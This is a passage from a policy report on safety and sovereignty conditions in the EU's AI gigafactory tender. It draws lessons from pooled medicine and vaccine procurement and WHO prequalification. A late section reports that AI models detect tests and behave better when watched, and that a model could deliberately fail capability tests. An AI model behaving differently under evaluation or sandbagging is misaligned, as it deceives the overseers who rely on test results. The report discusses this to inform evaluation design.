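Each consortium must appoint a coordinator, which leads the project and signs for it. The coordinator must be established in the EU, and European companies or citizens must control it. EuroHPC defines control broadly, so special voting rights and commercial or financial ties can count, as can a majority of the shares. An EU validation service checks the ownership documents, and a bidder that refuses to hand them over becomes ineligible. The contractor must report any later change at once. The penalty is termination, and this condition passes all four tests.

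However, it covers only the coordinator. Other consortium members may come from more than 60 countries, including the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The company that hosts and runs the data centre must be established in a member state, but the specifications do not require it to have European owners. So a European subsidiary of an American company could apparently take that role.

The data rule requires operators to keep operational data, logs and metadata inside the EU and under the law of a member state. Inspectors can check where the servers are and who has administrator access. EuroHPC also prohibits operators from subcontracting core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU, and it can check this against the list of subcontractors. It is much harder to check the further requirement that no ineligible foreign government can obtain the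 data in practice, because government demands for data are often secret.

Anchor customers are those whose long commitments make a gigafactory financially viable, and they can include the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An anchor customer may run its share of the machines in its own way, and these rules on sovereignty and data location may not apply to the services it sells from them. EuroHPC JU sets no ceiling on that share in the specifications and only expects bidders to plan for a broader range of customers over time. Its June slides had described a contract clause that kept all data in the EU, with no exception for anchor customers.

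German industry groups had wanted stricter terms. In a March 2026 letter, KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of German AI companies, and the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz argued that giving publicly funded capacity to non-European companies, particularly hyperscalers, would be inconsistent, and asked for clear priority for European users. The association's members would gain from such a rule, but the inconsistency is real, because the EU reserves the time it buys for users in the EU and associated countries while also helping to fund capacity that hyperscalers may rent.

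### Who may use the machines

The exemption for anchor customers does not cover user screening. Operators must screen every request for access, and EuroHPC JU applies this rule to the whole facility "without exception", including capacity that a hyperscaler resells to its own clients. This is the closest the tender comes to a use condition, and on paper it covers the end user.

The screening requirement may not be specific enough, because each consortium designs its own screening, which only has to be "robust". The rule on nationality is clearer. Under Article 12b, users from outside the EU must meet the same eligibility conditions as companies that want to join a consortium. In June, EuroHPC JU described this as access only for users from "like-minded" countries. The current list of eligible countries leaves out China and Russia.

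Each gigafactory must have a Public Governance Body, made up of one representative of the European Commission and one from each national authority that funds the site. The body regularly monitors what types of users have access and how the operator screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, it may "suggest" further measures, but the specifications give it no power to order them. Resold capacity is harder to monitor. The operator cannot see a hyperscaler's clients, so the hyperscaler would have to share their details or screen them itself, and EuroHPC has not specified which.

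Screening also looks mainly at who the user is. EuroHPC's stated concerns are the EU's strategic interests, autonomy and security, especially when foreign companies are involved. A start-up that planned to train a model for breaking into computer systems might well pass because it is European.

The Public Governance Body must approve in advance any access agreement with an entity from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. Article 12b itself contains this rule, so neither the operator nor EuroHPC can waive it, and anyone can tell afterwards whether an agreement had approval. However, the operator has to recognise which agreements raise concerns, and bidders write their own procedures for doing so. A numerical trigger, like the 7 million chip-hours in the invented release clause, would leave the operator less discretion. The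 body's members also have a stake in approving agreements, since their governments paid for the gigafactory and want it to find customers.

### Security of the site

The easiest security condition to check is that operators must be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or have a dated plan for certification. Outside auditors issue the certificates, so EuroHPC does not have to judge compliance with the standard itself. Bidders must also present a plan for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

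Operators that handle sensitive work must also comply fully with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and add strong physical protection. EuroHPC's examples of sensitive work are defence-related research and simulations of critical infrastructure, and they do not include training very powerful AI models. An operator could reasonably treat such training as sensitive too, because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could use it without any of its safeguards. The specifications do not settle whether this training counts as sensitive, and they do not use anything like RAND's five security levels.

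The June slides also include a rule against diverting chips. Operators must buy and use the chips only for their own gigafactory and may not transfer them without EuroHPC's agreement. (Operators that buy American chips must also comply with American restrictions.) The rule against diversion is specific, inspectors can check it by counting chips, and only the buyers can grant an exception. It would pass all four tests if the contract attached a penalty.

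### Legal compliance and yearly reports

The gigafactories must comply with the EU's AI Act. This clause restates existing law, so it adds no new duty, though it may give the governments an extra remedy. The Act places most of its duties on companies that develop, sell or use AI systems, so gigafactory operators have few duties under it, except perhaps when they offer finished models through Layer 3.

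Each year by 31 January, the company that hosts the gigafactory must also send EuroHPC's Governing Board an audit report and data on how people used the EU's access time. The regulation does not list what the audit must cover, and it leaves out the hours that commercial customers use, where the largest training runs may well take place. National governments arrange reporting and audits of their own hours in separate agreements with EuroHPC.

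### Tests for speed and none for danger

The gigafactories will be large enough to train models above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, which is about 7 million H100-equivalent hours. At its minimum starting size, a Lot 1 gigafactory could reach that threshold in under 12 days if it did nothing else. A large gigafactory after expansion would need about three days. EuroHPC also asks operators to do their best to give governments one undivided block of capacity for exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training large foundation models.

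Neither the minimum requirements nor the award criteria include an evaluation condition. Bidders must provide test results for the hardware, including how fast it trains a model to a set quality and how quickly a large model running on it answers a user. These speed tests are worth 15 technical points, as many as service quality, cybersecurity and trustworthiness combined. The specific security conditions in the June summary of the contract cover chips, American restrictions and the location of data, not tests of models.

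The governments are buying some safety services. In Layer 3, these include guardrails (software that filters a model's inputs and outputs), compliance tools, and ways to audit a system against the AI Act. All of Layer 3, including finished models and other services, is worth up to 6.25 points of the final score. A city government could use the guardrails to stop its chatbot from giving out private data. The specifications do not require developers to use the guardrails, which are designed for models already in use and so would not show whether a newly trained model can help someone build a weapon.

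Still, the purchase could make an evaluation condition easier to implement if every gigafactory already has auditing tools and staff who understand them. But the governments would also need tests for dangerous abilities and somebody independent of the operator to run them.

### Who sets the rules for the public hours

EuroHPC could require tests for some users without changing the tender. Article 12b allows EuroHPC's Governing Board to set the conditions for the EU's own access time, with special rules for strategic and security projects. The regulation already makes the EU's time free for public bodies, companies doing certain EU-funded research, and smaller companies working on their own innovations.

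The EU may also give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier" models, and EuroHPC would choose these projects in an EU-wide competition. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. Most users of free time have no duty to share anything, but this requirement shows that the EU is willing to set a condition on what a developer does with a finished model. The competition's rules could easily also require winners to test their models before sharing them. Testing would matter more here than elsewhere, because nobody can recall a model after others have copied it.

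The Governing Board's conditions would not cover the national share, which is at least as large as the EU's. Each government decides how to use its own hours, and according to EuroHPC JU it may also resell them or pass them on commercially. To cover those hours, EuroHPC would have to write the same conditions into its agreement with each government. Commercial customers will probably use two-thirds or more of the capacity, and a duty to test their models would have to be in the Framework Contract with the operator.

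## Bargaining power: what a pool can demand from sellers

The European governments will be minority customers of the data centres they help to finance. This casts doubt on the first premise of the argument for safety conditions, that sellers accept terms from a pool that they would refuse to one small country. Medicine pools are good evidence for this premise as far as prices go. They also give reason for caution, because PAHO spent years defending one demand that its suppliers disliked and eventually granted exceptions to it.

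### Why a large buyer can move a seller, and when it cannot

A seller makes a concession when losing the customer would cost it more. A vaccine manufacturer loses little if one small island stops buying, so it can set the price. Thirty countries that buy together can withhold a noticeable share of a year's sales. They also make the manufacturer's work easier, since it answers one tender and can plan production around a forecast.

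A larger buyer does not always get a lower price, though. Wang and Zahur (2024), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, a working paper from Queen's University in Canada, summarise the theory that the effect depends on how the seller's costs change as it sells more. Suppose two countries each want one batch of a medicine, worth $10 million to that country, and buyer and seller always split the gain from a deal equally. The first batch costs $2 million to make, and the second costs $6 million because the factory has to run overtime. The seller treats a country negotiating alone as the extra customer, whose batch costs $6 million. They split the $4 million gain, so each country pays $8 million. If the countries negotiate together, the two batches are worth $20 million and cost $8 million to make. Splitting the $12 million gain gives a price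 of $14 million, or $7 million each.

Suppose the costs are reversed, so that the first batch costs $6 million because of the set-up work and the second only $2 million. Each country alone would pay $6 million, and together they would still pay $7 million each. Pooling raises the price here because neither country can leave the set-up cost to the other any more. Unbuilt data centres have this cost structure, since the building and the power connection cost the same whether the operator sells one hour or a million. If a pool's commitment decides whether a site gets built, the operator may expect the pool to pay a good part of that first cost.

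A pool's bargaining power also depends on the seller's alternatives. If a factory is sold out and another customer would take whatever the pool refuses at the same price, the seller loses nothing if the pool walks away. A pool is therefore weakest where supply is short and richer buyers are waiting. Judging by the best data on drug prices, having only a few sellers is less of a problem in itself.

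### What pooling did to drug prices

Wang and Zahur studied purchases that the Global Fund paid for in 106 low- and middle-income countries from 2007 to 2017. The records cover antibiotics and drugs for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and list each order's price, manufacturer, and promised and actual delivery dates. A country could buy directly from a manufacturer, through a national medical store, through a UN agency such as UNICEF, or through the Global Fund's own pooled mechanism. Wang and Zahur compared the prices a country paid for the same drug in years when it used different channels, adjusting for national income, population, disease burden and patents.

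Prices were clearly lower through the two international channels, while the effect of national medical stores was smaller and statistically uncertain. The estimates below are relative to buying directly from the manufacturer.

| Purchases | Global Fund pool | UN agencies |
|---|---|---|
| All | −30% | −23% |
| Countries buying small volumes of the drug | −43% | −32% |
| Countries buying large volumes of the drug | −22% | −17% |
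| Drugs with more concentrated sellers | −37% | −29% |
| Drugs with less concentrated sellers | −20% | −15% |
| Drugs first approved before 1990 | −36% | −29% |
| Drugs first approved in 1997 or later | −15% | −13% |

(The figures are differences in logarithms, which Wang and Zahur read as percentages. The exact reductions are slightly smaller, about 26% in place of 30%, for example.)

Small buyers gain most from pooling because they have the least bargaining power on their own. The discount is also larger where sellers are few, which Wang and Zahur attribute to a big international buyer's ability to stand up to a dominant supplier. Order size explains very little of the discount, since orders through the Global Fund's pool were only about 8% larger than direct ones and doubling an order lowered the price by about 2%. The saving seems to come from negotiating many separate orders together,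 which is encouraging for a compute pool whose members each want a modest number of hours.

Countries choose their purchasing channel, so comparing prices across channels could be misleading. A country might turn to the pool during an epidemic, when prices are high anyway. Wang and Zahur therefore predicted each country's channel for one drug from how it bought its other drugs. The estimated discount shrank to 20–22% for the Global Fund's pool and to 15–21% for the UN agencies. Using individual orders instead of yearly averages, which gives large countries more weight, lowered the estimates to 20% and 13%. The discount remains, but a fifth is a safer figure than a third. PAHO (2026) puts the savings from its own funds at "often of around 50%" on many products, but it has an interest in reporting a high number. The price studies that Parmaksiz and colleagues reviewed mostly also found that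 pooling lowers prices.

Members of a pool also wait longer. About half of the orders in the Global Fund data arrived late. Buying through its pool cut the share of late orders by 26 percentage points but added about 105 days to the time between order and delivery, which averaged 132 days for direct purchases. Governments had to order early so that the combined volume would qualify for the agreed discount. Orders through UN agencies took about as long as direct ones. Delay is a bigger problem for compute, because chips become outdated quickly.

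These results also leave out the Global Fund's quality rules, which apply to every purchase it finances, including those that countries make directly from a manufacturer. The discount came from bargaining power, but the Fund can impose these rules because it provides the money. A pool might therefore find it easier to attach a safety condition to a grant than to an order.

### The dispute over PAHO's lowest-price clause

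PAHO's vaccine contracts have included a "most favoured nation" clause, which requires a supplier to give PAHO the lowest price it offers any buyer. The clause was workable for older vaccines that several companies made cheaply, but it ran into difficulty in the 2000s. New vaccines against pneumococcal disease and rotavirus came from one or two companies each, and those companies wanted tiered pricing, in which the poorest countries pay the least and middle-income countries, including most of Latin America, pay more.

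The two systems cannot both operate in full. In mid-2008 PAHO signed its first agreement for a pneumococcal vaccine with Wyeth, the only supplier, at $26.35 a dose, according to PAHO's *The Pan American Health Organization Revolving Fund for Vaccine Procurement* (2009). That was less than a third of the price in richer countries. KFF's *PAHO Board To Discuss ‘Revolving Fund’ Vaccine System*, citing the Financial Times, reports that companies were meanwhile discussing $7 a dose for the poor countries that Gavi supports. Under PAHO's clause, a supplier that sold even one dose at $7 in Africa would have to cut its price to PAHO by about $19 a dose, so it would be better off refusing the African discount. The World Bank, which managed advance commitments to buy pneumococcal vaccine, objected to the clause for this reason.

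A few countries belonged to PAHO and were also poor enough to qualify for Gavi's support. Guyana, Honduras and Nicaragua asked Gavi to increase its grants to cover PAHO's price for the pneumococcal vaccine. Gavi's board refused, unanimously reaffirmed its support for tiered pricing, and asked its staff to take up the clause with PAHO and others. Wyeth offered to donate 3.1 million doses, which went to Rwanda and Gambia rather than the Americas. Talks on transferring Gavi's money for pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines had begun in November 2007. They produced an agreement on rotavirus vaccine in October 2008, but PAHO's account from August 2009 describes the pneumococcal question as still open after more than a year's delay.

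Then the companies found a way around the clause. *A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011), a critical study of tiered pricing, reports that under the advance-commitment scheme GSK charged $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the supply of its newer pneumococcal vaccine and $3.50 for the rest. PAHO could not get those prices and at first decided not to buy. Brazil, which negotiated separately, agreed to pay $16 a dose, falling to $7 in later years, and obtained the technology to make the vaccine itself. PAHO later accepted $14.85. GSK supplied the Gavi countries in two-dose vials and PAHO in single-dose vials, so that the cheap vaccine and the expensive one counted as different presentations. *The Right Shot*, a report by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, describes this as side-stepping the clause.

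Rotavirus vaccine prices followed the same pattern. GSK offered the vaccine to Gavi at $2.50 a dose. Devex's *Gavi unveils new vaccine price reduction deals* reports that this was 67% below the lowest price then available, so that price must have been about $7.50. A vaccine of the same two-dose type still costs $6.50 on PAHO's 2026 list.

PAHO's members complained that its secretariat had granted exceptions on price terms under pressure from the industry and international funders (*Principles of the Pan American Health Organization Revolving Fund for Vaccine Procurement*, 2013). That October they adopted a resolution of the same title, under which PAHO's director was to run the Revolving Fund "without exception" according to its principles and review the exceptions already made. PAHO (2025) still listed the resolution as active.

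The clause did not bring the two price levels together. PAHO's *Revolving Fund for Access to Vaccines Prices for the Calendar Year 2026* (2026) lists the 13-valent pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against 13 strains, at $13.50. *Inequitable Distribution of Global Economic Benefits from Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination* reports that low-income countries could get Pfizer's version for $2.75 in 2023. PAHO maintains, however, that its members pay the lowest price of any countries outside Gavi, and that similar countries elsewhere pay two or three times as much on average. The pool's size evidently still gave it some bargaining power, even where the clause had failed.

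Competition from a new supplier did more to lower prices than ten years of arguing over a contract term. The Serum Institute of India began selling a 10-valent vaccine that low-income countries could buy for $1.50 in 2023. PAHO's 2026 list has a 10-valent vaccine at $2.00 in five-dose vials and $2.90 in single doses, the same two vial sizes that UNICEF (2024) lists for the Serum Institute. PAHO's members now pay $4.50 for a three-dose course of the cheaper rotavirus vaccine, compared with $13 for the two-dose course.

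The clause's merits are disputed. Defenders of tiered pricing hold that it gets new vaccines to the poorest countries first, and the clause would have made that harder. Critics cited in *Charting the evolution of approaches employed by the Global Alliance for Vaccines* argue that tiered pricing has priced middle-income countries out of the same vaccines, though the review finds the evidence on both sides patchy. Moon and colleagues add that sellers end up deciding each country's tier.

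A pool that wants to set other kinds of terms can learn from how the clause was weakened. The clause seemed binding because it was clear, PAHO could compare published prices, and no supplier could waive it. But a supplier could change the packaging, and PAHO's own secretariat could grant exceptions. The clause also demanded a lot of suppliers, because it interfered with their sales to everybody else. The exceptions that members complained about concerned prices. PAHO's quality standards burdened suppliers much less, because other large buyers rely on the same WHO approval. A safety condition that applies to a whole data centre, including the part the pool does not use, is more like the price clause than the quality standards, because it also affects the supplier's business with other customers.

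### How large the European order is

The seven gigafactories must have at least 4 × 25,000 + 3 × 40,000 = 220,000 H100-equivalents when they open and at least 4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 after expansion. Most owners of AI chips don't publish how many they have, so a comparison with the rest of the world has to start from spending.

Leicht estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, would cost $275–300 billion to buy and install in fairly secure data centres, or a little under $100,000 each. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. If they spend half of that on AI chips and the sites that house them, they could buy and install about 3.6 million Blackwells. Each does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so the five companies would add about 9 million H100-equivalents in one year.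 The true number could easily be a few million higher or lower, but an error of that size would not change the conclusion.

The European gigafactories' opening capacity is about 2.4% of that figure, which covers one year's purchases by five companies, and their full capacity is just under 7%. Their share of the chip industry's yearly output is smaller, because other companies and countries buy chips too, and so is their share of the world's stock, which also includes chips from earlier years. Both shares will have shrunk further by the time the sites open.

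Public buyers will hold at most about 34% of the gigafactories' capacity if the states only match the EU's contribution, assuming computing hours are allocated in proportion to funding. That share is about 75,000 H100-equivalents at the start and 204,000 after expansion.

The budgets are just as far apart. The first phase involves €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from the states. The five American companies invest €2 billion in a little over a day. The whole programme would total €10 billion if the states only match the EU and the next EU budget provides its share, and the companies invest that much in about six days. Leicht reports that Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster from xAI. At that rate, it would spend the programme's €10 billion in about nine months.

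### The case that middle powers have little leverage

In an essay on importing AI, Leicht argues that everyone outside the United States and China is already outmatched on money, energy, chips and talent, and that European plans aim for the capacity America had a year earlier. Buyers also can't stockpile computing hours, so they are exposed to every change in supply. Leicht distinguishes three dangers for importers: a supplier can raise its prices, it can divert scarce capacity to customers it prefers, or its government can cut the importer off. Competition between suppliers protects against price rises, but a contract is a weak defence against diversion, because the supplier can always plead a shortage.

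Good terms are harder to get on chips than on AI services because Nvidia could sell its whole output to American customers. Washington can also block exports, and in *The Moonshot* Leicht expects it would be tempted to do so if a group of allies came close to the American frontier in AI.

Leicht does find some leverage. Nvidia wants many customers so that it doesn't depend on a few giants, and it has influence in Washington. Countries outside the United States also control parts of the chip supply chain, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips and the memory that South Korea makes. Leicht proposes that a coalition threaten to withhold these if the United States stops the coalition's chip purchases, and calls this a highly risky bet. The proposal asks only that sales continue, and a coalition that used its strongest threat for that could hardly use it again to obtain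 safety terms.

### The case that a pool has some

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four strategies for middle powers, on the grounds that it amplifies their influence. The European purchase applies a version of this strategy in two ways.

One source of a pool's bargaining power is guaranteed demand. The governments promise to pay for computing hours over five years, and a consortium can show that promise to its lenders. The promise is worth most when private demand is uncertain. An operator that fears a fall in prices will make some concessions to a customer that cannot leave, but it will concede much less while capacity is short.

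The other is joint buying of chips, which paragraph 21 of Article 12b provides for. Seven consortia that would each be a small buyer on their own would together order about 30,000 Rubin chips for the opening phase and about 82,000 for the full one, at EuroHPC's rate of 7.3 H100s to one Rubin. The drug data favour joint buying, since small buyers facing concentrated sellers gained most from pooling. But those discounts were about half as large on newer drugs as on old ones, and few rich customers were competing for cheap malaria tablets, whereas many are competing for the newest AI chips. A joint contract might secure a place in the queue or a better delivery date, which matters a good deal to a consortium with 18 months to open its site. It is unlikely to make Nvidia change a chip or police its other customers.

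Both sides of this debate are partly right because they have different sellers in mind. Leicht is mostly concerned with the chipmaker and the American government behind it. In the European tender, the sellers are the companies that run data centres, which have far less bargaining power.

### Chipmakers, operators and users

An operator needs things that only governments can provide, at least in a given place, and it has to win one of seven awards. The pool's bargaining power is therefore greatest before EuroHPC signs the contracts. How much the pool can demand depends on what the award is worth to the winner, which is less than the contract sum. Suppose a Lot 2 consortium would receive €400 million from the EU and its host state for the first phase, and could sell the same hours to a cloud company for €370 million. The public contract is then worth €30 million more to the consortium than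 the commercial sale, plus whatever it saves on loans because payment is certain. If the conditions cost more than that, the consortium would raise its price or not bid.

Conditions that apply to the whole site use up that margin quickly. If governments buy 34% of the hours and the other customers refuse to pay for extra security, each 1% increase in the site's costs raises the price of the public hours by almost 3%. A measure that costs 5% of the site's budget would make those hours nearly 15% more expensive. The increase is smaller if banks or hospitals want the same protection and share the cost, so a pool does well to start with conditions that other customers would also like. Commercial customers are less likely to support testing models for dangerous abilities, because their own models would be tested.

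The largest of those customers may have more influence over an operator than the governments do. EuroHPC may have had other reasons for loosening the data rule for anchor customers between June and July, but the change resembles PAHO's exceptions, which were made for the parties whose business the project most needed to keep.

The pool has the stronger position with users, because it gives away hours that many developers would otherwise have to pay for. The public third of one large gigafactory at its opening size is about 13,600 H100-equivalents. A developer using all of it would pass the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold in about three weeks, so free public hours could produce a model that deserves testing. A European start-up or university that could not otherwise get that much computing would probably agree to testing in return. A company that already rents a cluster for more than a billion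 dollars a month does not need the public hours. A pool that buys only hours can influence such a company, if at all, through an operator that wants to keep the pool as a customer.

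## Quality conditions: from approved medicines to evaluated AI models

A pool with bargaining power still needs a clear standard for sellers to meet. PAHO can reject a vaccine that lacks prequalification without debating what makes a good vaccine, because the World Health Organization (WHO) has already decided that for every buyer. The second premise of the argument for safety conditions is that a pool buying computing power could use a similar standard for AI models.

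WHO spent decades building its standard for large buyers. According to *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated with World Health Organization*, it began in 1974 by checking vaccines that UNICEF bought, and it made the checks a formal programme in 1987. It added medicines in 2001, when agencies wanted cheap generic HIV drugs from India and many had little confidence in the Indian regulators. It added diagnostic tests in 2010 and, according to the Global Fund (2021), set up a unit for mosquito nets and similar products in 2016. Its prequalified list now includes more than 1,700 products. International agencies were buying such goods before WHO prequalified them, so a purchasing pool does not have to wait for a finished standard, though it needs something else to rely on until then.

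### How a medicine gets onto the list

An Indian company that wants to sell a generic HIV tablet to a purchasing pool, for example, sends WHO a dossier on the tablet's ingredients, manufacturing process and shelf life. The dossier must also show that the copy works like the original, usually through a bioequivalence study, in which volunteers take each version at different times and a laboratory measures how much of the drug reaches their blood and how fast. Experts from richer and poorer countries review the dossier together. About a third of them were African when *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries* described the programme.

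WHO's inspectors also visit the factory and any contract research organisation, a firm that runs studies for the manufacturer. A diagnostic test must perform well in a laboratory that WHO has approved, as *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* explains. Nets have their own review. WHO received the Chinese company Tianjin Yorkool's application for one on 21 January 2025 and sent the company its *Letter of Prequalification* (2025) on 2 December. In the letter, WHO calls the net acceptable "in principle" for purchase by UN agencies and countries, which leaves the buyers to check what arrives.

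As of 2010, most recipients of Global Fund money could buy an HIV medicine if either WHO or a strict regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had approved it, according to *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment*. The American HIV programme, PEPFAR, accepted only the FDA's approval. WHO approved its first generic pill combining several HIV drugs in 2003, but the FDA didn't approve its first until mid-2006, so for about three years PEPFAR couldn't buy a kind of pill that other programmes could.

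When only one approved version of a medicine is available, or none, the Global Fund can consult an Expert Review Panel convened by WHO. The manufacturer must already have applied to WHO or a strict regulator for a full review. The panel weighs the risk of using the product against the risk of leaving patients untreated, and its permission lasts up to 12 months. Buyers can therefore purchase the medicine before the full review ends, while the manufacturer still has a reason to finish it.

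Approval covers a design and a factory, so buyers test individual batches as well. A Global Fund scheme for malaria medicines tested 10% of batches before shipment until September 2011. None failed, and the scheme then halved the share, according to the Global Fund's *AMFm medicines testing*. WHO is stricter about mosquito nets and recommends that buyers take three from every batch and test all their physical and chemical properties.

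Manufacturers must report changes to an approved product, and WHO can suspend or remove the product. The Global Fund's *Precautionary measures* (2025) warned buyers in October 2025 that WHO had suspended a net supplied by the Chinese company Fujian Yamei. Another notice, listed on the Global Fund's *Information Notice* page, concerned every diagnostic test made by Meril Diagnostics.

### Does approval mean much?

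WHO prequalification seems to be a useful guide to quality. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed laboratory tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Companies that apply for approval are probably better run, so WHO's review probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A buyer that only wants good medicine can use the list either way.

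A shared standard can also lower prices by letting many manufacturers compete for the same order. *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines* reports that prices of common HIV treatments fell by more than 80% between 2004 and 2008, and attributes the drop to WHO's guidelines, prequalification and pooled purchasing together.

The drawback is that a pool can only buy what is on the list. For *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO’s prequalification programme*, Nebot Giralt, Ronse and Ravinetto (2020) interviewed 17 people from 15 small and medium-sized organisations that buy medicines. Most wanted WHO to cover more products, such as essential antibiotics, and they worried about irregular supplies and sometimes high prices of approved products.

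### The HIV medicines that left the list in 2004

In 2004 WHO inspectors visited contract laboratories that had run bioequivalence studies for Indian manufacturers and found that some of the studies behind WHO's approvals fell short of international standards. In May WHO removed two HIV medicines made by Cipla from its list of approved medicines, and in August it removed three made by Ranbaxy. In November Ranbaxy withdrew its remaining HIV medicines from the list, and Hetero, another Indian company, withdrew six.

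Many patients were already taking these tablets. WHO advised them to continue if they had no alternative, because interrupting HIV treatment is dangerous and nobody had shown that the tablets themselves were bad. Cipla's two medicines were back on the list by the end of November.

WHO had relied on data from laboratories that the manufacturers hired, and it found the faults by visiting those laboratories and reading their records. A purchasing agency that examined only the tablets or the dossier would have missed them. Every buyer that trusted the list had shared WHO's mistake but also got the correction at once, which is a fair argument for one competent approver over many weak ones.

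Bad paperwork can also be a warning about the company. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and the company paid $500 million.

### Fifty-two million mosquito nets

The second failure happened after approval. Malaria programmes use nets treated at the factory with insecticide that must survive at least 20 washes. Between January 2017 and April 2018 the Global Fund paid $106 million for 52 million nets from TANA Netting, 28 million of them through its own purchasing pool. In November 2018 TANA reported that the factory, owned by a sister company, had been using an unapproved chemical recipe and that someone had falsified records to hide it.

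The Global Fund's *Procurement of Sub-standard Long-Lasting Insecticidal Nets* (2021), a report by its inspector general, describes how the factory's output rose from at most 15,000 nets a day to as many as 300,000 within a year. The factory certified that each batch met WHO's specification, but when the Global Fund tested undistributed nets in 2019, 51 of 56 batches failed. The failed batches held 11.4 million nets, about 92% of those in the tested batches. TANA objected that heat in storage had damaged some of the nets. Nobody can now work out how many of the 52 million were substandard, because the factory's records had disappeared.

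Buyers had tested nets before shipment and missed the problem. The pool's purchasing agent tested one batch from each consignment and skipped two heat-related tests that WHO requires. Most countries that bought for themselves were more careful and tested every batch. The Global Fund did receive a few warnings. In November 2017 its quality team learned that 11 batches bound for Rwanda had failed a test of how well the insecticide survives washing, and in June 2018 two batches in Afghanistan failed. The team recommended larger samples, but in Afghanistan nobody followed up. Three people at the Global Fund were responsible for supporting compliance with its quality rules.

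WHO's approval was sound for the net it had examined. Once the factory changed the recipe, the approval no longer applied to the nets buyers were getting, and it may have made them less watchful. The Global Fund later gave WHO $750,000 for assessing nets and inspecting factories, well under 1% of what it had spent on TANA's nets in those 16 months.

### Counting the parts

A case published in June 2026 concerns a similar undeclared change. A rapid test for HIV or malaria contains a strip that reacts with blood. Manufacturers cut the strips from large sheets, and WHO's approval depends on who makes the sheets. The Global Fund (2026) found that an unnamed supplier almost entirely stopped buying sheets from the approved manufacturer in 2014 and apparently told neither WHO nor its customers.

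Few of the tests were left to examine, so the inspectors compared the number of sheets the supplier bought with the number of tests it delivered. One sheet yields 84 strips. In 2018 the supplier bought 5,000 HIV sheets, enough for 420,000 tests, but delivered about 2 million tests to programmes that the Global Fund finances. At least 1.6 million of those tests must have contained strips from somewhere else. Over five years, about 30.8 million of the 34.4 million HIV and malaria tests it supplied must have contained such strips. The inspectors drew no conclusion about whether the tests worked.

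The same arithmetic would work well for a compute pool because operators meter hours. If a developer has used 10 million H100-hours and submits a model that could have been trained with 1 million, the administrator should ask what happened to the other 9 million.

A requirement to buy approved goods can also fail more simply, when suppliers deliver counterfeits. In 2010 Burkina Faso's contracts required nets that WHO had recommended, but two local suppliers delivered about 1.9 million counterfeits. The Global Fund (2015) found that one of them, a partnership between an IT distributor and a property company, had paid as little as €0.34 per net when approved nets cost about €3.41. The counterfeits came in bales of 100, as the partnership's bid had said they would, although the genuine manufacturer used bales of 50.

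### What would count as an approved model?

A medicine passes if its contents match its description, which a laboratory can check. With an AI model, the pool would mostly want to know whether it can do something dangerous that nobody planned, such as breaking into networks. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have tried hard enough.

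The pool would first have to decide what it is approving. A developer may adjust a model every few weeks, connect it to new tools, or add a filter that blocks harmful requests, and each change can affect what the whole system does. The pool could identify the tested version by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anything in the file changes. This works well for a model whose weights the developer publishes, because anyone can compute the code. If the model stays on the developer's servers, whoever checks it needs permission.

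The tests are also hard to time. A half-trained model may behave quite differently from the finished one, but by release the developer's staff may have used the finished model for months. The pool would also want some tests during training, run somewhere secure enough to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Someone also has to test the models. The developer knows its model best, but its own results have the same weakness as the batch certificates for TANA's nets. Government institutes are more independent. The British one, founded in 2023 and now called the AI Security Institute, has tested many of the leading models, but it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also run tests. Their access depends largely on the developer, and ranges from a short trial of the public version to work inside the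 company with unreleased models. A pool could improve on this by making access a term of the contract. The Global Fund's inspectors rely on contractual rights of this kind because they have no legal power to demand documents.

The greatest gap is the lack of a safety threshold. The EU has come closest to setting one with its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025, which developers may sign to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also report their results to the European Commission and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. But each company defines its own risk levels and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Code therefore gives a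 pool a decent list of subjects and procedures to copy into a contract, but no pass mark.

### Models that recognise a test

A mosquito net performs the same whether or not a laboratory is testing it, but AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

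The problem is worse for some tests than for others. A model that solves a difficult hacking task has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test, whereas a model that behaves honestly in a test may be honest or may have recognised the test. A model could also fail a hacking task on purpose, which is harder to rule out, although testers can train the model on similar tasks to bring out abilities it hides. A pool can therefore trust tests of what a model can do more than tests of how it chooses to behave.

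### A contract with blank annexes

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a useful test of whether a pool could fill these gaps by careful drafting. They are a template that public bodies can attach to a contract for an AI system used for a purpose the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

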